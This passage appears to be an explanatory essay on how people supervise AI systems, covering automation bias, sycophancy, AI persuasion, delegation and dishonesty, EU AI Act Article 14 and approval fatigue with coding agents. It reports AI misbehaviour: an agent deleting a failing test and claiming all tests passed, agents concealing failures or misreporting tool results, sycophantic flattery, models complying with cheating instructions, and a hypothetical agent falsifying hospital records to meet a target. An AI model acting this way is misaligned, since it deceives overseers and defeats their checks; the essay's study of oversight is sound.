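| Plain error | The advice is wrong and she accepts it | No | A camera system passes a cracked bolt, and the inspector signs it off |
| Anchoring | She sees the advice first, and it pulls her own estimate towards it | No | An insurance assessor sees a repair estimate of £4,000 before inspecting a car, and settles on £4,500 instead of the £7,000 she would have chosen |
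| Selective information | She sees only part of the evidence | No | An alarm filter in a nuclear plant hides a slow fall in coolant pressure |
| Flattery | The system agrees with her or praises her | No | An engineer asks a chatbot whether she can skip a test, and it compliments her judgement |
| Persuasion | The system argues for a conclusion | Usually, but not always the system's own | A consultant questions a recommendation and gets a page of statistics defending it |
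| Deception | The system gives her a false belief because that serves a goal | Yes | A coding agent deletes a failing test and reports that every test passed |

In the calculation above, the AI's mistakes are the 5%. The other influences mostly raise the 20%. The AI's mistakes also raise the 20% when automation bias leads her to accept them unchecked.

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) cites research in which people were more likely to agree with an AI's decision if they saw it before forming their own. The assessor could avoid this anchoring by inspecting the car first. But deciding first carries its own risk, since the doctors who committed to a diagnosis before seeing the AI's often clung to a wrong one.

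Selective information is harder to guard against, because a supervisor can reason well from what she has and still be wrong. The alarm filter is an imagined case from AI Frontiers in which the engineers take sensible actions that fail because the software has labelled the real problem harmless. Programmers who supervise AI agents face a similar problem. Mitchell and colleagues describe experienced developers who treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do, and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. If the agent also wrote the tests, the developer is relying on it for both the code and the evidence that the code works.

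A model trained to give convincing answers may defend a wrong one convincingly, even if nobody wants to mislead the supervisor. Philosophers disagree about whether an AI system can intend anything, but the practical question for the supervisor is whether a false report exists because it helps the system reach a goal. Her checks will catch some ordinary errors by chance, but a system that is hiding something can put it where she doesn't look. Mitchell and colleagues cite cases of agents that gave reasons unrelated to what drove their actions, or concealed failures in their reports.

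### The same wrong advice to several people

If several people supervise one system, its mistakes reach all of them at once. Baker, Hinton and colleagues (2026) studied this in *The Timing Dependencies of Trust* with 17 people in virtual reality. Each watched the view from a drone flying over dark countryside and had 2.5 seconds to classify each object as a target or not. A marker over the object turned red if an AI classified it as a target and blue if not. Participants knew that the AI made mistakes and that the decision was theirs.

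One AI coloured the marker at once and was right 78% of the time, while the other took about 0.9 to 1.6 seconds and was right 90% of the time. Baker and colleagues then combined the recorded answers into simulated teams of up to eight people, weighting each answer by response time.

| Share of correct answers | Fast AI | Slow AI |
|---|---|---|
| Individuals, when the AI was right | 87.1% | 90.3% |
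| Individuals, when the AI was wrong | 50.2% | 61.1% |
| Teams of eight, when the AI was right | 99.0% | 100% |
| Teams of eight, when the AI was wrong | 74.1% | 100% |

Baker and colleagues conclude that the fast AI led people to make the same errors, so adding members couldn't cancel them out. People had time to look at the object before the slow AI gave its advice, and their errors were less alike.

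That explanation is plausible, but the table doesn't establish it. If people are right only half the time, adding more of them doesn't improve a simple majority vote, even when their errors are unrelated. Eight independent people who are each right 61.1% of the time should reach about 73% by majority vote, so the perfect score of the slow AI's teams is probably due partly to the weighting, or to the rule that late answers counted as misses. The slow AI was also more accurate, so people may have treated the two AIs differently.

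The large drop in individual accuracy is more convincing, though it comes from comparing bad advice with good advice, not with no advice. The people in these teams also never met, while real colleagues could have talked each other out of an error or into one. Still, a hospital that installs one scoring program on every ward should expect its nurses to be wrong about the same kinds of patient at the same time, and a nurse who asks another ward for a second opinion may get an answer based on the same program.

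### Flattery

A flattering system also destroys the independence of the two judgements, this time because its answer depends on the nurse's. Suppose she misses 20% of the patients who are getting worse, and asks a chatbot to check her judgement of each patient. If the chatbot always agrees with her, they still miss 20%, but she now feels that someone has checked her judgement.

Researchers call excessive agreement or praise from an AI sycophancy. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, measured it in 11 language models. They gave the models 2,000 posts from an internet forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. Readers had judged every one of these posters to be in the wrong, but the models took the poster's side 51% of the time on average.

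Cheng and colleagues report that, across three sets of questions, the models endorsed people's actions 49% more often than humans did. The 49% seems to be a gap in percentage points, because it matches the average of the three separate figures (48, 51 and 47) and because a relative increase can't be calculated for the forum posts, where the human rate was zero.

They then asked 800 people to discuss a real quarrel of their own with either a flattering model or one willing to disagree. Those who got the flattering model ended up about 25% more convinced that they had been right and about 10% less willing to make amends. They also rated its answers more highly and trusted it more. An earlier version of the study (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) offers a possible reason. The flattering model was less likely to mention the other person or how things looked to them.

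In another of the experiments, people read the same reply labelled as coming from either an AI or a person, and the label didn't affect how much the reply swayed them. But flattery had more effect on people who thought their adviser was objective. That is discouraging for workplaces, where staff may well think software is objective.

These were private quarrels, and nobody in the experiments was supervising anything. Unlike the forum posters, a supervisor usually has some facts to check advice against. People's preference for the model that misled them is the finding most likely to apply to supervisors, because many organisations judge software partly by asking staff whether they like it.

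Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, found the same preference in ordinary use. Two of the four researchers work at Anthropic. The team analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's model Claude from one week in December 2025, using other Claude models to rate them. They looked for "disempowerment potential", meaning that a conversation could lead someone to hold false beliefs, make value judgements that were not really their own, or act against their values.

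Even the most common severe risk, that of false beliefs, appeared in only 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Claude tended to agree with something the user already believed, or to give a precise answer to a question that nobody could answer precisely. It seldom invented the falsehood. Moderate or severe risks of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in fewer than 1% of those about software development. In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, users approved of those with moderate or severe risks more often than average.

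The low figure for software offers limited reassurance, because Sharma and colleagues screened out purely technical exchanges before rating the rest for distorted beliefs and for value-laden decisions that users had handed over. A programmer who accepts faulty code without reading it would probably fit neither category. The ratings also mostly describe what could happen. Only 0.048% of conversations showed signs that the user had actually adopted a false belief, though the researchers think they missed many cases, since people who act on bad advice may never come back to say so.

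Mitchell and colleagues connect these findings to training. Developers often use people's reactions to improve a model. If supervisors approve answers because they find them agreeable, or because of approval fatigue, the next version of the model is trained on approvals given without a real check.

### Persuasion

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) tested AI models against people who persuade professionally or competitively. In one experiment, 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, chose the issues, spent about eight paid hours preparing, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. In text conversations on British policy questions, they moved people's agreement by 8.3 percentage points compared with a chat on a neutral topic. The AI moved it by 4.6 points more than the debaters did.

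The AI's advantage seems to have come from volume. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it. These limits also cut its checkable factual claims from about 37 per conversation to 12.

The total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate ones. Whether people felt their partner had made things up was almost unrelated to how much of what they heard was false (a correlation of 0.05). For a supervisor, a long answer full of claims is more convincing and takes longer to check.

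The AI was also more than three times as effective as professional fundraisers at getting people to donate part of a £1 bonus to charity. Its influence on opinions mostly wore off, falling from 12.9 points to 1.9 among people whom the researchers contacted again five to ten months later. That may be reassuring about elections, but a nurse decides whether to call a doctor within minutes of reading the advice, before the effect has time to fade.

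A field experiment provides contrary evidence. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) gave 3,160 registered American voters a general-purpose chatbot to use as they liked. For some, the chatbot covertly argued against their view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally. Others used an ordinary chatbot for eight weeks and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

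Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, while the single open conversation moved them by 0.36. When the researchers treated one of the survey questions as a vote, the covert argument shifted the result by about 1 percentage point, which could easily have been zero, and the open conversation shifted it by about 21 points.

Covert persuasion failed partly because there were few opportunities for it. Even after the researchers added news stories and suggested topics to prompt more talk about the economy, 40% of the covert group never had a conversation that mentioned basic income. Their lack of exposure can't fully explain the failure, because if they were unaffected, the average shift among the rest was still only 0.034 / 0.60, or about 0.06 standard deviations. But the rest had only a few such conversations, each with a passing remark about basic income.

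For supervisors, by contrast, the subject comes up every time they do their job. The nurse reads a score for every patient. A smaller test within the same project may be the better guide to their situation. The researchers paid participants to discuss social media with the chatbot, which gave some a rosy view and others a balanced one. The rosy version shifted opinions by 0.168 standard deviations, about five times as much as the covert campaign, and a shift of 0.101 remained three weeks later.

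None of these persuasion experiments tested trained supervisors. The participants were voters and online survey takers, who had little at stake and no duty to check anything. Training and access to other evidence might make supervisors harder to persuade, but time pressure and long shifts might make them more susceptible.

The closest evidence on professionals is a study of 72 Boston Consulting Group employees, which Walsh describes in *How generative AI 'persuasion bombs' users*, an article for the MIT Sloan School of Management. The consultants used GPT-4 to decide which of a fictitious company's clothing brands deserved investment, and many questioned it to check its reasoning. When challenged, the model tended to give more statistics supporting its first answer. If the consultant persisted, it apologised, flattered them and promised that it was being thorough, but did not change its conclusion.

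Downes, a commentator on education technology, fairly objects that the study used a 2023 model and that the task may not have had a correct answer, in which case the model was only arguing for a reasonable opinion. Walsh also gives no figure for how often the model persuaded a consultant to drop a correct objection.

The study still raises a problem with checking an AI by arguing with it. A challenge is informative only if the system responds differently when it is wrong. If it defends 90% of its right answers and 90% of its wrong ones, a supervisor who sees it defend an answer learns nothing about whether that answer is right. A sycophantic model that gives in 90% of the time, whether it was right or wrong, is equally uninformative. In both cases she needs other evidence, so the researchers advise staff to check facts outside the chat.

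### Advice, delegation and dishonesty

An AI can also affect what a supervisor is willing to do. Researchers often test this by having participants roll a die in private and report the number, paying them more for higher numbers. Nobody can tell whether a particular person lied, but honest reports should average 3.5.

*The corruptive force of AI-generated advice* (2021) describes one such experiment, in which the language model GPT-2 wrote the advice. People who read no advice reported an average of 4.22, above the 3.5 expected from honest reports, so some were already cheating. Advice to be honest did not change this average. Advice that encouraged dishonesty raised it to 4.99, which roughly doubled the excess over 3.5.

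Leib, Köbis and colleagues (2023), in *Corrupted by Algorithms?*, found the same pattern among 1,817 people with a somewhat newer model. Advice written by humans had the same effect as advice written by the AI, and telling people which one they were reading made no difference. Advice to be dishonest probably gave people an excuse for something they already had a reason to do, which would also explain why advice to be honest had no effect.

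Delegating a task can have a larger effect than taking advice. In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) had people either report ten die rolls themselves or delegate the reporting to a simple program, which they could instruct in one of three ways.

| How people reported the rolls | Share who were honest |
|---|---|
| By themselves | 95% |
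| By giving the program an exact rule for each number | About 75% |
| By choosing example data for the program to learn from | About 50% |
| By setting a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | About 15% |

The vaguer the instruction, the more people cheated. With the dial, they could profit from a lie without ever having to spell it out.

The 15% figure exaggerates the effect somewhat. The dial had seven settings and only one counted as honest, so a person who set it at random would have counted as honest about 14% of the time. But the main results also held when Köbis and colleagues analyzed the numbers people reported instead of sorting them into categories.

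When people wrote their instructions in ordinary language, they asked human and machine helpers for about the same amount of cheating in the die task, and asked machines for slightly more in a second task about tax evasion. When told to cheat fully, human helpers complied only about 25% to 40% of the time, even though refusing cost them money, while language models complied about 60% to 95% of the time. The models included GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which are now old, and later ones may refuse more often. Adding an explicit ban on misreporting to the end of the user's instructions reduced the cheating most.

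Delegation doesn't harm every aspect of how people treat each other. *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions* describes an experiment in which people were about as generous to partners who had chosen to let a language model decide for them as to partners who had been randomly assigned to have the model decide.

A hospital manager might tell an AI agent to get the average emergency wait below four hours. The agent could do it by recording each patient's arrival a little late. The manager never asked for that, and may prefer not to find out how the average fell. A clerk given the same target might have refused to change the records, or told somebody. Workers who can refuse are an independent check on their supervisors, and a hospital that replaces the clerk with an obedient agent loses that check.

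### Should a supervisor defer to a better system?

If a supervisor is less accurate than the system and the system keeps influencing her, it is reasonable to ask whether she should be there. The argument against her is short:

1. If a system is more accurate than its supervisor, she should defer to it.
2. A supervisor who always defers checks nothing.
3. So there is no point in supervising a system that is more accurate than its supervisor.

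The second premise is nearly true by definition. A nurse who follows every score might still report that the screen has frozen, but she will never catch a wrong score.

The first premise can mean that if the nurse had to follow either the score or her own judgement for every patient, she should follow the more accurate one. It can also mean that she should defer to the score in each individual case. The conclusion requires the second meaning, which doesn't follow from the score being more accurate on average.

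A system's errors usually cluster, which is how the nurse in the first example could add 20 correct judgements per 1,000 by taking over the rare cases, though she was less accurate overall than the early-warning score. She doesn't need to sort the cases perfectly. She was 10 percentage points less accurate than the score on routine cases, so each routine case she mistakes for a rare one means a tenth of a correct judgement fewer on average. She would have to make that mistake 200 times per 1,000 cases to cancel the gain.

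But she has to recognise most of the rare cases, and the nursing study in AI Frontiers suggests this is the hard part. The AI's prediction seemed to change how the misled participants thought about the patient. Morey, Rayo and Woods don't think these participants were being lazy or had decided to leave the judgement to the AI. This reply to the argument therefore depends on the supervisor's independent judgement, which advice tends to weaken.

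People may also have information that the system lacks. Suppose a man's score gives him a 5% risk of getting seriously worse, and the nurse sees that he looks grey. If greyness is ten times as common among patients who get seriously worse as among those who don't, and the score doesn't already reflect it, the odds go from 5:95 to 50:95, a risk of about 34%. She should call the doctor. Her observation can improve the software's estimate even if the software is generally a better judge than she is.

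Checking an answer can also be much easier than producing it. Most people would need a while to find two whole numbers above 1 that multiply to 8,051, but anyone with a calculator can confirm in seconds that 83 and 97 do. A pharmacist can check a program's claim that two drugs interact by looking them up, and a mathematician can run a computer-generated proof through a proof checker. When such checks are available, a supervisor can be far less capable than the system and still catch its errors. But much of what people supervise is harder to check. The nurse has no quick way to confirm that a man will be stable until morning, and a programmer can test whether code does what she thought to ask of it, but it is harder to test whether the code does anything else.

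All three replies become weaker as systems improve. If a hospital replaces an AI that errs in 5% of cases with one that errs in 1%, the new one without a supervisor lets through errors in 1% of cases, the same as the old one did with an independent supervisor. When a system is that accurate, already has all the relevant information, and produces answers that are hard to check, the argument is probably right that a person shouldn't review every case. But someone still has to monitor the system as a whole to find out whether its error rate in this hospital is really 1%, and whether it stays there.

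Authority over goals is different because it doesn't rest on accuracy. Suppose a system correctly predicts that an operation would give a patient a 70% chance of living five more years, but would probably leave her unable to speak. That doesn't settle whether she should have the operation, because she might care more about talking to her grandchildren for one year than about living for five. Even a system with far more medical knowledge than everyone in the hospital would have no authority to make that choice for her.

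Sharma and colleagues similarly treat values as "something that each person must discover for themselves", and think that even a well-meaning AI can disempower people by replacing their value judgements with its own. They don't object to deference itself. A patient's decision to do whatever her doctor recommends can be a good one if she understands her situation and the result fits what she cares about.

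A defender of the argument could answer that people are often wrong about what they want, and that a system might learn to predict which choice the patient would later be glad she made. That prediction would be useful to her, as a good friend's would be, but she would still decide how much weight to give it, because she will have to live with the outcome.

This reply leaves people with less authority than it may seem to. The patient still decides whether to have the operation, and the hospital decides how many false alarms to accept, but the nurse has no reason to overrule a score on a factual question. The people in charge also have to state their goals clearly enough to be responsible for them. The manager who asked only for a shorter average wait had full authority over the goal, and she used it to avoid knowing what her request involved.

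## Human oversight as a required safeguard

Human oversight means that people have both the duty and the means to supervise a system. A hospital may keep a nurse in charge of its early-warning software because it believes she improves the results. European Union law will require many organisations to keep such a person even if they don't believe this. A law can create a duty to supervise much more easily than it can give people the means to do so.

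### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires human oversight of "high-risk" AI systems. A system can be high-risk because of its use, such as sorting job applications or grading students, or because it is part of a product that already needs safety approval, such as a medical device. The ward's software would probably count as a medical device. Most coding agents are in neither group, so a programmer who approves an agent's actions usually does so because her employer or the agent's developer set it up that way.

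*Article 14*, the European Commission's online edition of the text as it stood on 27 July 2026, sets out the duty in five paragraphs. Paragraph 1 requires providers, the companies that develop these systems, to design them so that people can "effectively" oversee them in use. Paragraph 2 says the purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, especially those that remain after the provider has met the Act's other requirements. Oversight is therefore meant to supplement those requirements rather than make up for a failure to meet them.

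Paragraph 3 requires the safeguards to suit the system's risks, its autonomy and the setting. The provider can build them into the system or specify measures for the deployer (the organisation that uses it) to carry out. Paragraph 4 lists what the overseer must be able to do, "as appropriate and proportionate".

| Point | What the overseer must be able to do | For the nurse |
|---|---|---|
| (a) | Understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for faults | Know that a beta blocker lowers the score, and notice a sensor that has stopped updating |
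| (b) | Remain aware of the tendency to rely on its output automatically or too much ("automation bias") | Remember that a low score may stop her looking at the patient |
| (c) | Interpret the output correctly | Read a low score as a low estimated risk, not as proof that he is well |
| (d) | Decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output | Call a doctor despite the low score |
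| (e) | Intervene, or stop the system in a safe state | Switch off the software without losing the heart monitor's own alarm |

Paragraph 5 adds a rule for systems that identify people from a distance, for example by matching faces in a crowd. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it. Separate confirmation matters because Skitka's two-person crews, who worked together, caught no more than individuals did. But the rule does not apply to policing, migration, border control or asylum where it would be disproportionate under EU or national law, even though a false match in those settings could lead to someone losing their freedom.

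Point (b) is unusual for a law in naming a psychological bias, but it requires only awareness, which has a poor record as a remedy. Awareness only partly helped Skitka's students, and wrong advice still misled doctors trained in AI literacy. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, argue that the Act's focus on providers does not adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. For example, a software company can put a warning on the screen, but the hospital decides how many patients each nurse has. The awareness requirement will also be hard to enforce, because an inspector can confirm that the warning exists but not that a nurse has it in mind during a night shift.

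Article 26 separately requires deployers to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, as the compliance guide *Human Oversight (Article 14 EU AI Act)* explains, and to give them the necessary support. Neither Article 14 nor Article 26 mentions time, so a nurse who wanted fewer patients would have to argue that time counts as support.

### When the duty begins

Article 14 does not bind anyone yet. It was due to cover the first high-risk systems from August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed it to 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of their use, and to 2 August 2028 for those in regulated products such as medical devices. Lawmakers said they delayed it because the technical standards and the national arrangements for supervising and assessing systems were late. The missing standards are a particular problem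 for Article 14 because it does not define "effectively".

Systems already on the market when the duty begins will be exempt unless their designs change significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. A private hospital could therefore buy scoring software in early 2028 and use it for years without Article 14 applying. Under the same amendments, all organisations that provide or use AI no longer have to ensure that their staff are AI-literate, but must take measures to support their learning.

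### Aviation's four levels

Aircraft come under separate rules, but regulators must take Article 14 and the related requirements "into account" when writing them. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) sorts AI into four levels by what the AI leaves to people. The descriptions in this table follow EASA (2026), and the examples are invented.

| Level | What the AI does | Example |
|---|---|---|
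| 0 | Gathers and analyses information, with no link to a decision | Software sorts old maintenance records |
| 1: assistance | Supports a person's understanding or decision | A display compares airports for an emergency landing |
| 2: cooperation or collaboration | Decides or acts automatically under human oversight | A system changes the route while the crew supervise |
| 3: advanced automation | Operates with little or no human intervention in real time | A cargo drone flies with nobody watching |

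EASA introduced the term "human-AI teaming" with Level 2. Its guidance divides that level into cooperation, in which the system helps a person reach their own goal, and collaboration, in which both work towards a shared goal. Level 2 is broad enough that it could include both a system that waits for a pilot's veto and one that acts first and informs the pilot afterwards, although these leave the pilot with very different jobs.

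EASA comes closer than Article 14 to addressing whether anyone could do the overseer's job. It advises aviation authorities to ask whether the expected human role is realistic in normal and abnormal operations, and warns that placing a human "in the loop" is not enough.

It also links the testing of some tools to how much people rely on them. A tool may not need qualification, a formal demonstration that it is fit for its purpose, if someone fully and independently verifies its output. It does need qualification if people rely on the output in safety-related work without such a check. This is a sensible way to save effort as long as the check is actually done. If an engineer only skims the output before signing, the tool is used with neither qualification nor full verification.

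The levels are still guidance. EASA published its first proposed AI rules in November 2025, in response to the AI Act. They cover systems that assist people or cooperate with them. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reported in September that public comments had closed in March and that EASA had not yet responded to them. A second proposal will apply the general rules to particular parts of aviation. Level 3 is further behind. EASA (2026) released draft guidance on it for comment in June. Some Level 3 operations would have no person present, even remotely, so nobody could oversee individual decisions as they happen.

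### Approving a coding agent's steps

To prevent harm, an overseer needs time, information, competence, authority and a usable way to intervene. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) cites a similar list by Sterz and colleagues, which adds that overseers must be in control of themselves (not exhausted or drunk, for instance) and want to do the job properly.

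A programmer asks a coding agent to speed up a website's login page. The agent stops for her approval before it edits a file, installs software or runs a command. If it asks 120 times in a day and she needs a minute to understand each request, reviewing them properly takes two hours, a quarter of her working day. She could get through them in ten minutes by spending five seconds on each.

Faas and colleagues put four groups of three people under similar pressure, asking them to check an AI's marking of 82 student answers in 20 minutes, about 15 seconds per answer. Participants often tried to check them all, but found this ineffective and frustrating. They felt better about concentrating on borderline cases, on the AI's known weaknesses or, less helpfully, on answers that were easy and enjoyable to grade. This was a small design workshop, but it suggests that requiring a person to check everything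 may lead to poor checking and a job people don't want.

The programmer also has too little information. To judge a request such as "run database update", she has to know what the update changes, why the agent requested it, and what the agent did in the previous forty steps. Mitchell and colleagues describe records of an agent's steps as dense, fast-growing and spread across components that can change or disappear. Some records are also wrong, because agents can misreport what a tool returned or invent a tool that doesn't exist.

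Experts over-rely on AI too, especially slightly outside their own field. Mitchell and colleagues give the example of an experienced developer whose agent is writing in a programming language new to the developer. Such a developer may be an excellent programmer and still lack the competence for this particular job.

The reviewer formally has full authority, because the agent waits for her answer. But if her manager counts finished tasks, every refusal counts against her. She also wants the login page fixed, so she has a conflict of interest when deciding whether to let the agent proceed.

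The stop button works well for steps that she can undo. Stopping the agent halfway through a database update may leave the data in a worse state than if the update had finished or never started, and it is unclear what Article 14's "safe state" would mean in that case. Stopping the agent after it has published private data achieves very little. Her approval is therefore most useful just before an irreversible step, but the request for that step may look like the other 119 requests.

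### Green's critique

Ben Green, who studies governments' use of algorithms, examined 41 policies that call for people to oversee government algorithms, and concluded in 2022 that people often can't do what the policies expect of them. He argued that the policies then lend legitimacy to flawed systems, because an agency can answer criticism of its software by pointing out that a person has the final say. Johannes Walter, a researcher quoted in IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, similarly complains that too many people "perceive human oversight as a panacea".

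The harm from the second flaw depends on what an organisation would have done without an overseer. Suppose that one in every 1,000 steps a coding agent takes would destroy customer data and take 10,000 hours of work to repair, and that the programmer catches 30% of those steps.

| Arrangement | Expected loss per 1,000 steps |
|---|---|
| The agent can reach the data and nobody reviews its steps | 10,000 hours |
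| The agent can reach the data and the programmer reviews its steps | 7,000 hours |
| The agent can't reach the data | None from this cause |

Her reviews take about 17 hours at a minute each, so they are well worth doing if the company would otherwise have let the agent run unsupervised. But if the company gave the agent access to the data only because she would be reviewing, the decision results in 7,000 lost hours. Green worries that oversight rules encourage this kind of decision. Uber made a similar one when it accepted weak emergency braking because a person sat behind the wheel.

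Before an agency adopts an algorithm, Green would require it to show that using one is appropriate and that evidence supports the proposed form of oversight, and then to submit its case to public review.

### The moral crumple zone

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a human operator who takes the blame for a failure they had little power to prevent. Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, the operator shields the technology and the company behind it from blame. One of her cases is Air France flight 447, whose pilots were easy to blame for mishandling the aircraft, even though its automation had left them with misleading signals and little practice.

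The Uber crash is a less clear example of the idea. Prosecutors found no basis for holding the company criminally liable, and the operator later pleaded guilty to endangerment. She could have prevented the crash by watching the road, so she was not simply a scapegoat, but Uber had made the car's safety depend on her.

Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, warn that badly designed oversight can make people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the power to do so. The coding agent's approval log could easily have this effect. If the 87th request of the day deletes the customer data, the log will show that the programmer approved it, but not that she had only five seconds and a three-word description to go on. Investigators would need to find out which of the five conditions she had before deciding how much to blame her.

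### Replies to Green and Elish

Gaube and colleagues accept that oversight fails easily, but think organisations can design it to work. They judge it by whether harm becomes rarer and less severe, which is a lower standard than catching every error. They also divide the work among several people. When an AI checks brain scans for bleeding, a radiologist can correct single results, a senior radiologist can audit past decisions, and a safety officer can watch for a decline in the AI's accuracy.

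This is a good answer to the claim that people can't oversee these systems, because a person who can't spot a wrong result may still see that errors have doubled since March. It works less well when a single error can do serious harm, since a monthly review would find a deleted database only after customers had noticed. People at each layer may also become less careful because they expect the other layers to catch problems. Gaube and colleagues offer a framework and a template, but organisations have not yet shown that using them reduces harm.

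A defender of Article 14 could also argue that because it requires effective oversight, it should keep any system that nobody can oversee effectively off the market. That reading would support Green's position, but it depends on regulators being willing to reject a product because its overseers would fail. Providers could cite the phrase "as appropriate and proportionate" to contest such a rejection.

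People may also want a human involved for reasons other than accuracy. Faas and colleagues mention accountability and preserving human judgement in decisions that affect people's lives. Someone whose asylum claim has failed may reasonably want a person to hear why the decision is wrong, even if that person makes as many mistakes as the software. This is a strong reason to involve a human, but the official would still need the time to listen and the authority to change the decision.

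### Whether overseeing agents weakens the overseer

An organisation could give its overseers everything they need on the first day and still find them much worse at the job a year later. Mitchell and colleagues argue in an August 2026 position paper that this is happening to people who oversee AI agents, because "oversight degrades the overseer". The paper draws on other people's research, and some steps of its argument have much better support than others.

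| Step | What they document | What they infer |
|---|---|---|
| Approval fatigue | Reports that users approve request after request and stop paying close attention | Approval is an unreliable safeguard |
| Lost awareness | Older research on automation, and developers who become distant from the code they must review | Agents push their overseers out of the loop |
| Lost skill | Studies of other kinds of AI use, including weaker brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model | Overseers of agents lose the skills they need to oversee |
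| Worse training | People prefer flattering models, and developers use human feedback in training | Careless approvals train agents to produce work that is easy to approve |

Approval fatigue has the most direct support, although much of it is self-reported. The evidence on skill is less direct. Brain connectivity during essay writing doesn't show whether a programmer can still find a bug, and the colonoscopy studies, which did measure performance, reached conflicting results.

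The slogan may also be wrong about why skills fade. A programmer could lose skill because she has stopped writing code, not because she oversees an agent. To separate the two causes, researchers could follow two groups of programmers who spend equal time reviewing an agent's work, with only one group also writing code. If overseeing causes the loss, both groups should decline.

Approval rates alone can't show whether a reviewer is fatigued. Suppose a programmer approves 90% of an agent's requests in January and 98% in June. She may have stopped reading them, but a perfect reviewer would have the same approval rates if 10% of the requests were bad in January and only 2% in June. To measure fatigue, we need to know how many of the approved requests were bad.

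Mitchell and colleagues call the effect on training a "potential" feedback loop. For example, if an agent proposes 1,000 plans, of which 900 are good, an alert reviewer might approve 95% of the good plans and 30% of the bad ones, so about 3% of the approved plans are bad. A tired reviewer might approve 99% of the good plans and 90% of the bad ones, so about 9% of the approved plans are bad. The gap between the approval rates for good and bad plans has also shrunk from 65 percentage points to 9, so the tired reviewer's approvals carry much less information about quality. If that reviewer more readily approves short, confident plans, a developer who trains the next model on those approvals will get shorter and more confident plans, even if nobody intended that and the plans are no better.

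One of the three objections Mitchell and colleagues answer is that people will adapt to agents, as they learned when to trust search engines. They reply that people judge a search engine's results but authorise an agent's actions, and that agents are changing too fast for people to catch up. This reply is only partly convincing. The quiz players in *AI, Take the Wheel* adapted within one tournament because they soon learned which answers were right. A programmer will probably adapt to mistakes that break her program the same afternoon, but much less to a security hole that nobody finds for a year.

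Contrary to another objection, better tools, such as clearer explanations and logs, will not solve the problem, because they do not fix shifts that are too long. Mitchell and colleagues agree that these tools are necessary, but point out that a tired person has to read them, and that an explanation can be wrong or increase misplaced trust.

The last objection is that developers will align agents so well with people's wishes that they no longer need watching. Mitchell and colleagues answer that nobody has demonstrated this, and that training on people's preferences can't achieve it if people prefer answers that make them less vigilant. They add that developers increasingly train models on feedback from other AI systems, which makes human feedback less able to correct them. But this also weakens the feedback loop they describe, because a tired programmer's approvals can do less damage to the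 next model if fewer of them are used to train it.

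## Training, design and staffing against over-reliance

Mitchell and colleagues list more than twenty ways to keep a supervisor alert and competent, from enforced breaks to planted errors. Researchers have tested only some of them, mostly in short experiments. A remedy that helps with one problem may do nothing for another. Ten minutes of manual control might make a bored supervisor more alert without teaching her anything, and a yearly course won't do much for her attention during a night shift.

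### Handing a task back

One remedy for inattention is to return the automated task to the person for a while. Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996), in *Effects of adaptive task allocation on monitoring of automated systems*, tested this in a flight simulation with three half-hour sessions. Participants tracked a target and managed fuel by hand while automation watched the engines. Halfway through the second session, everyone in one group took over the engine task for ten minutes. In another group, only people whose monitoring had fallen below a set standard took it over. The control groups left the task automated throughout.

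All the groups were poor at spotting the automation's failures during the first 40 minutes. The two groups that had ten minutes of manual control caught significantly more failures afterward.

Only about 40 minutes of the experiment remained by then, so it can't show whether a nurse would need such a spell once an hour or once a month. It also doesn't show why the spell worked. Doing the task may have reminded people what a failure looks like, or the change may have relieved their boredom, in which case a short break would work just as well. A group that spent the ten minutes on an unrelated task would have helped distinguish these explanations.

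Handing a task back to a person means fewer correct judgements on that task whenever the machine is better at it. In the first example, the nurse judged 845 of 1,000 patients correctly on her own and would have judged 915 correctly if she had always followed the early-warning score. If she judged one patient in nine without the score, she would lose about eight correct judgements per 1,000. She would have to gain more than that on the other 889 patients, and she could, because recognising the rare cases would add about 18.

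Adaptive automation shifts work between person and machine as conditions change. *Triggering adaptive automation in naval command and control* describes its goal as keeping the person's workload within a suitable range. Too little work can be as harmful as too much. A quiet hour is therefore a much better time than an emergency to hand a task back to the person.

### Making people accountable

People who expect to justify a decision have a reason to check it. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000), in *Accountability and automation bias*, found less automation bias among participants they held accountable for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions. In a later experiment, *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid’s Reliability Affect Human Performance*, 52 students identified friends and enemies in simulated combat with an aid that was right either 60% or 80%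 of the time. The less reliable aid led to more errors only among students who were not held accountable.

The result in professionals was less encouraging. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, in *Automation bias*, gave airline-type flight scenarios to pilots who were used to highly automated cockpits. Telling pilots that they were accountable made no significant difference. Pilots who felt accountable, regardless of what they were told, checked the automation more and made fewer errors.

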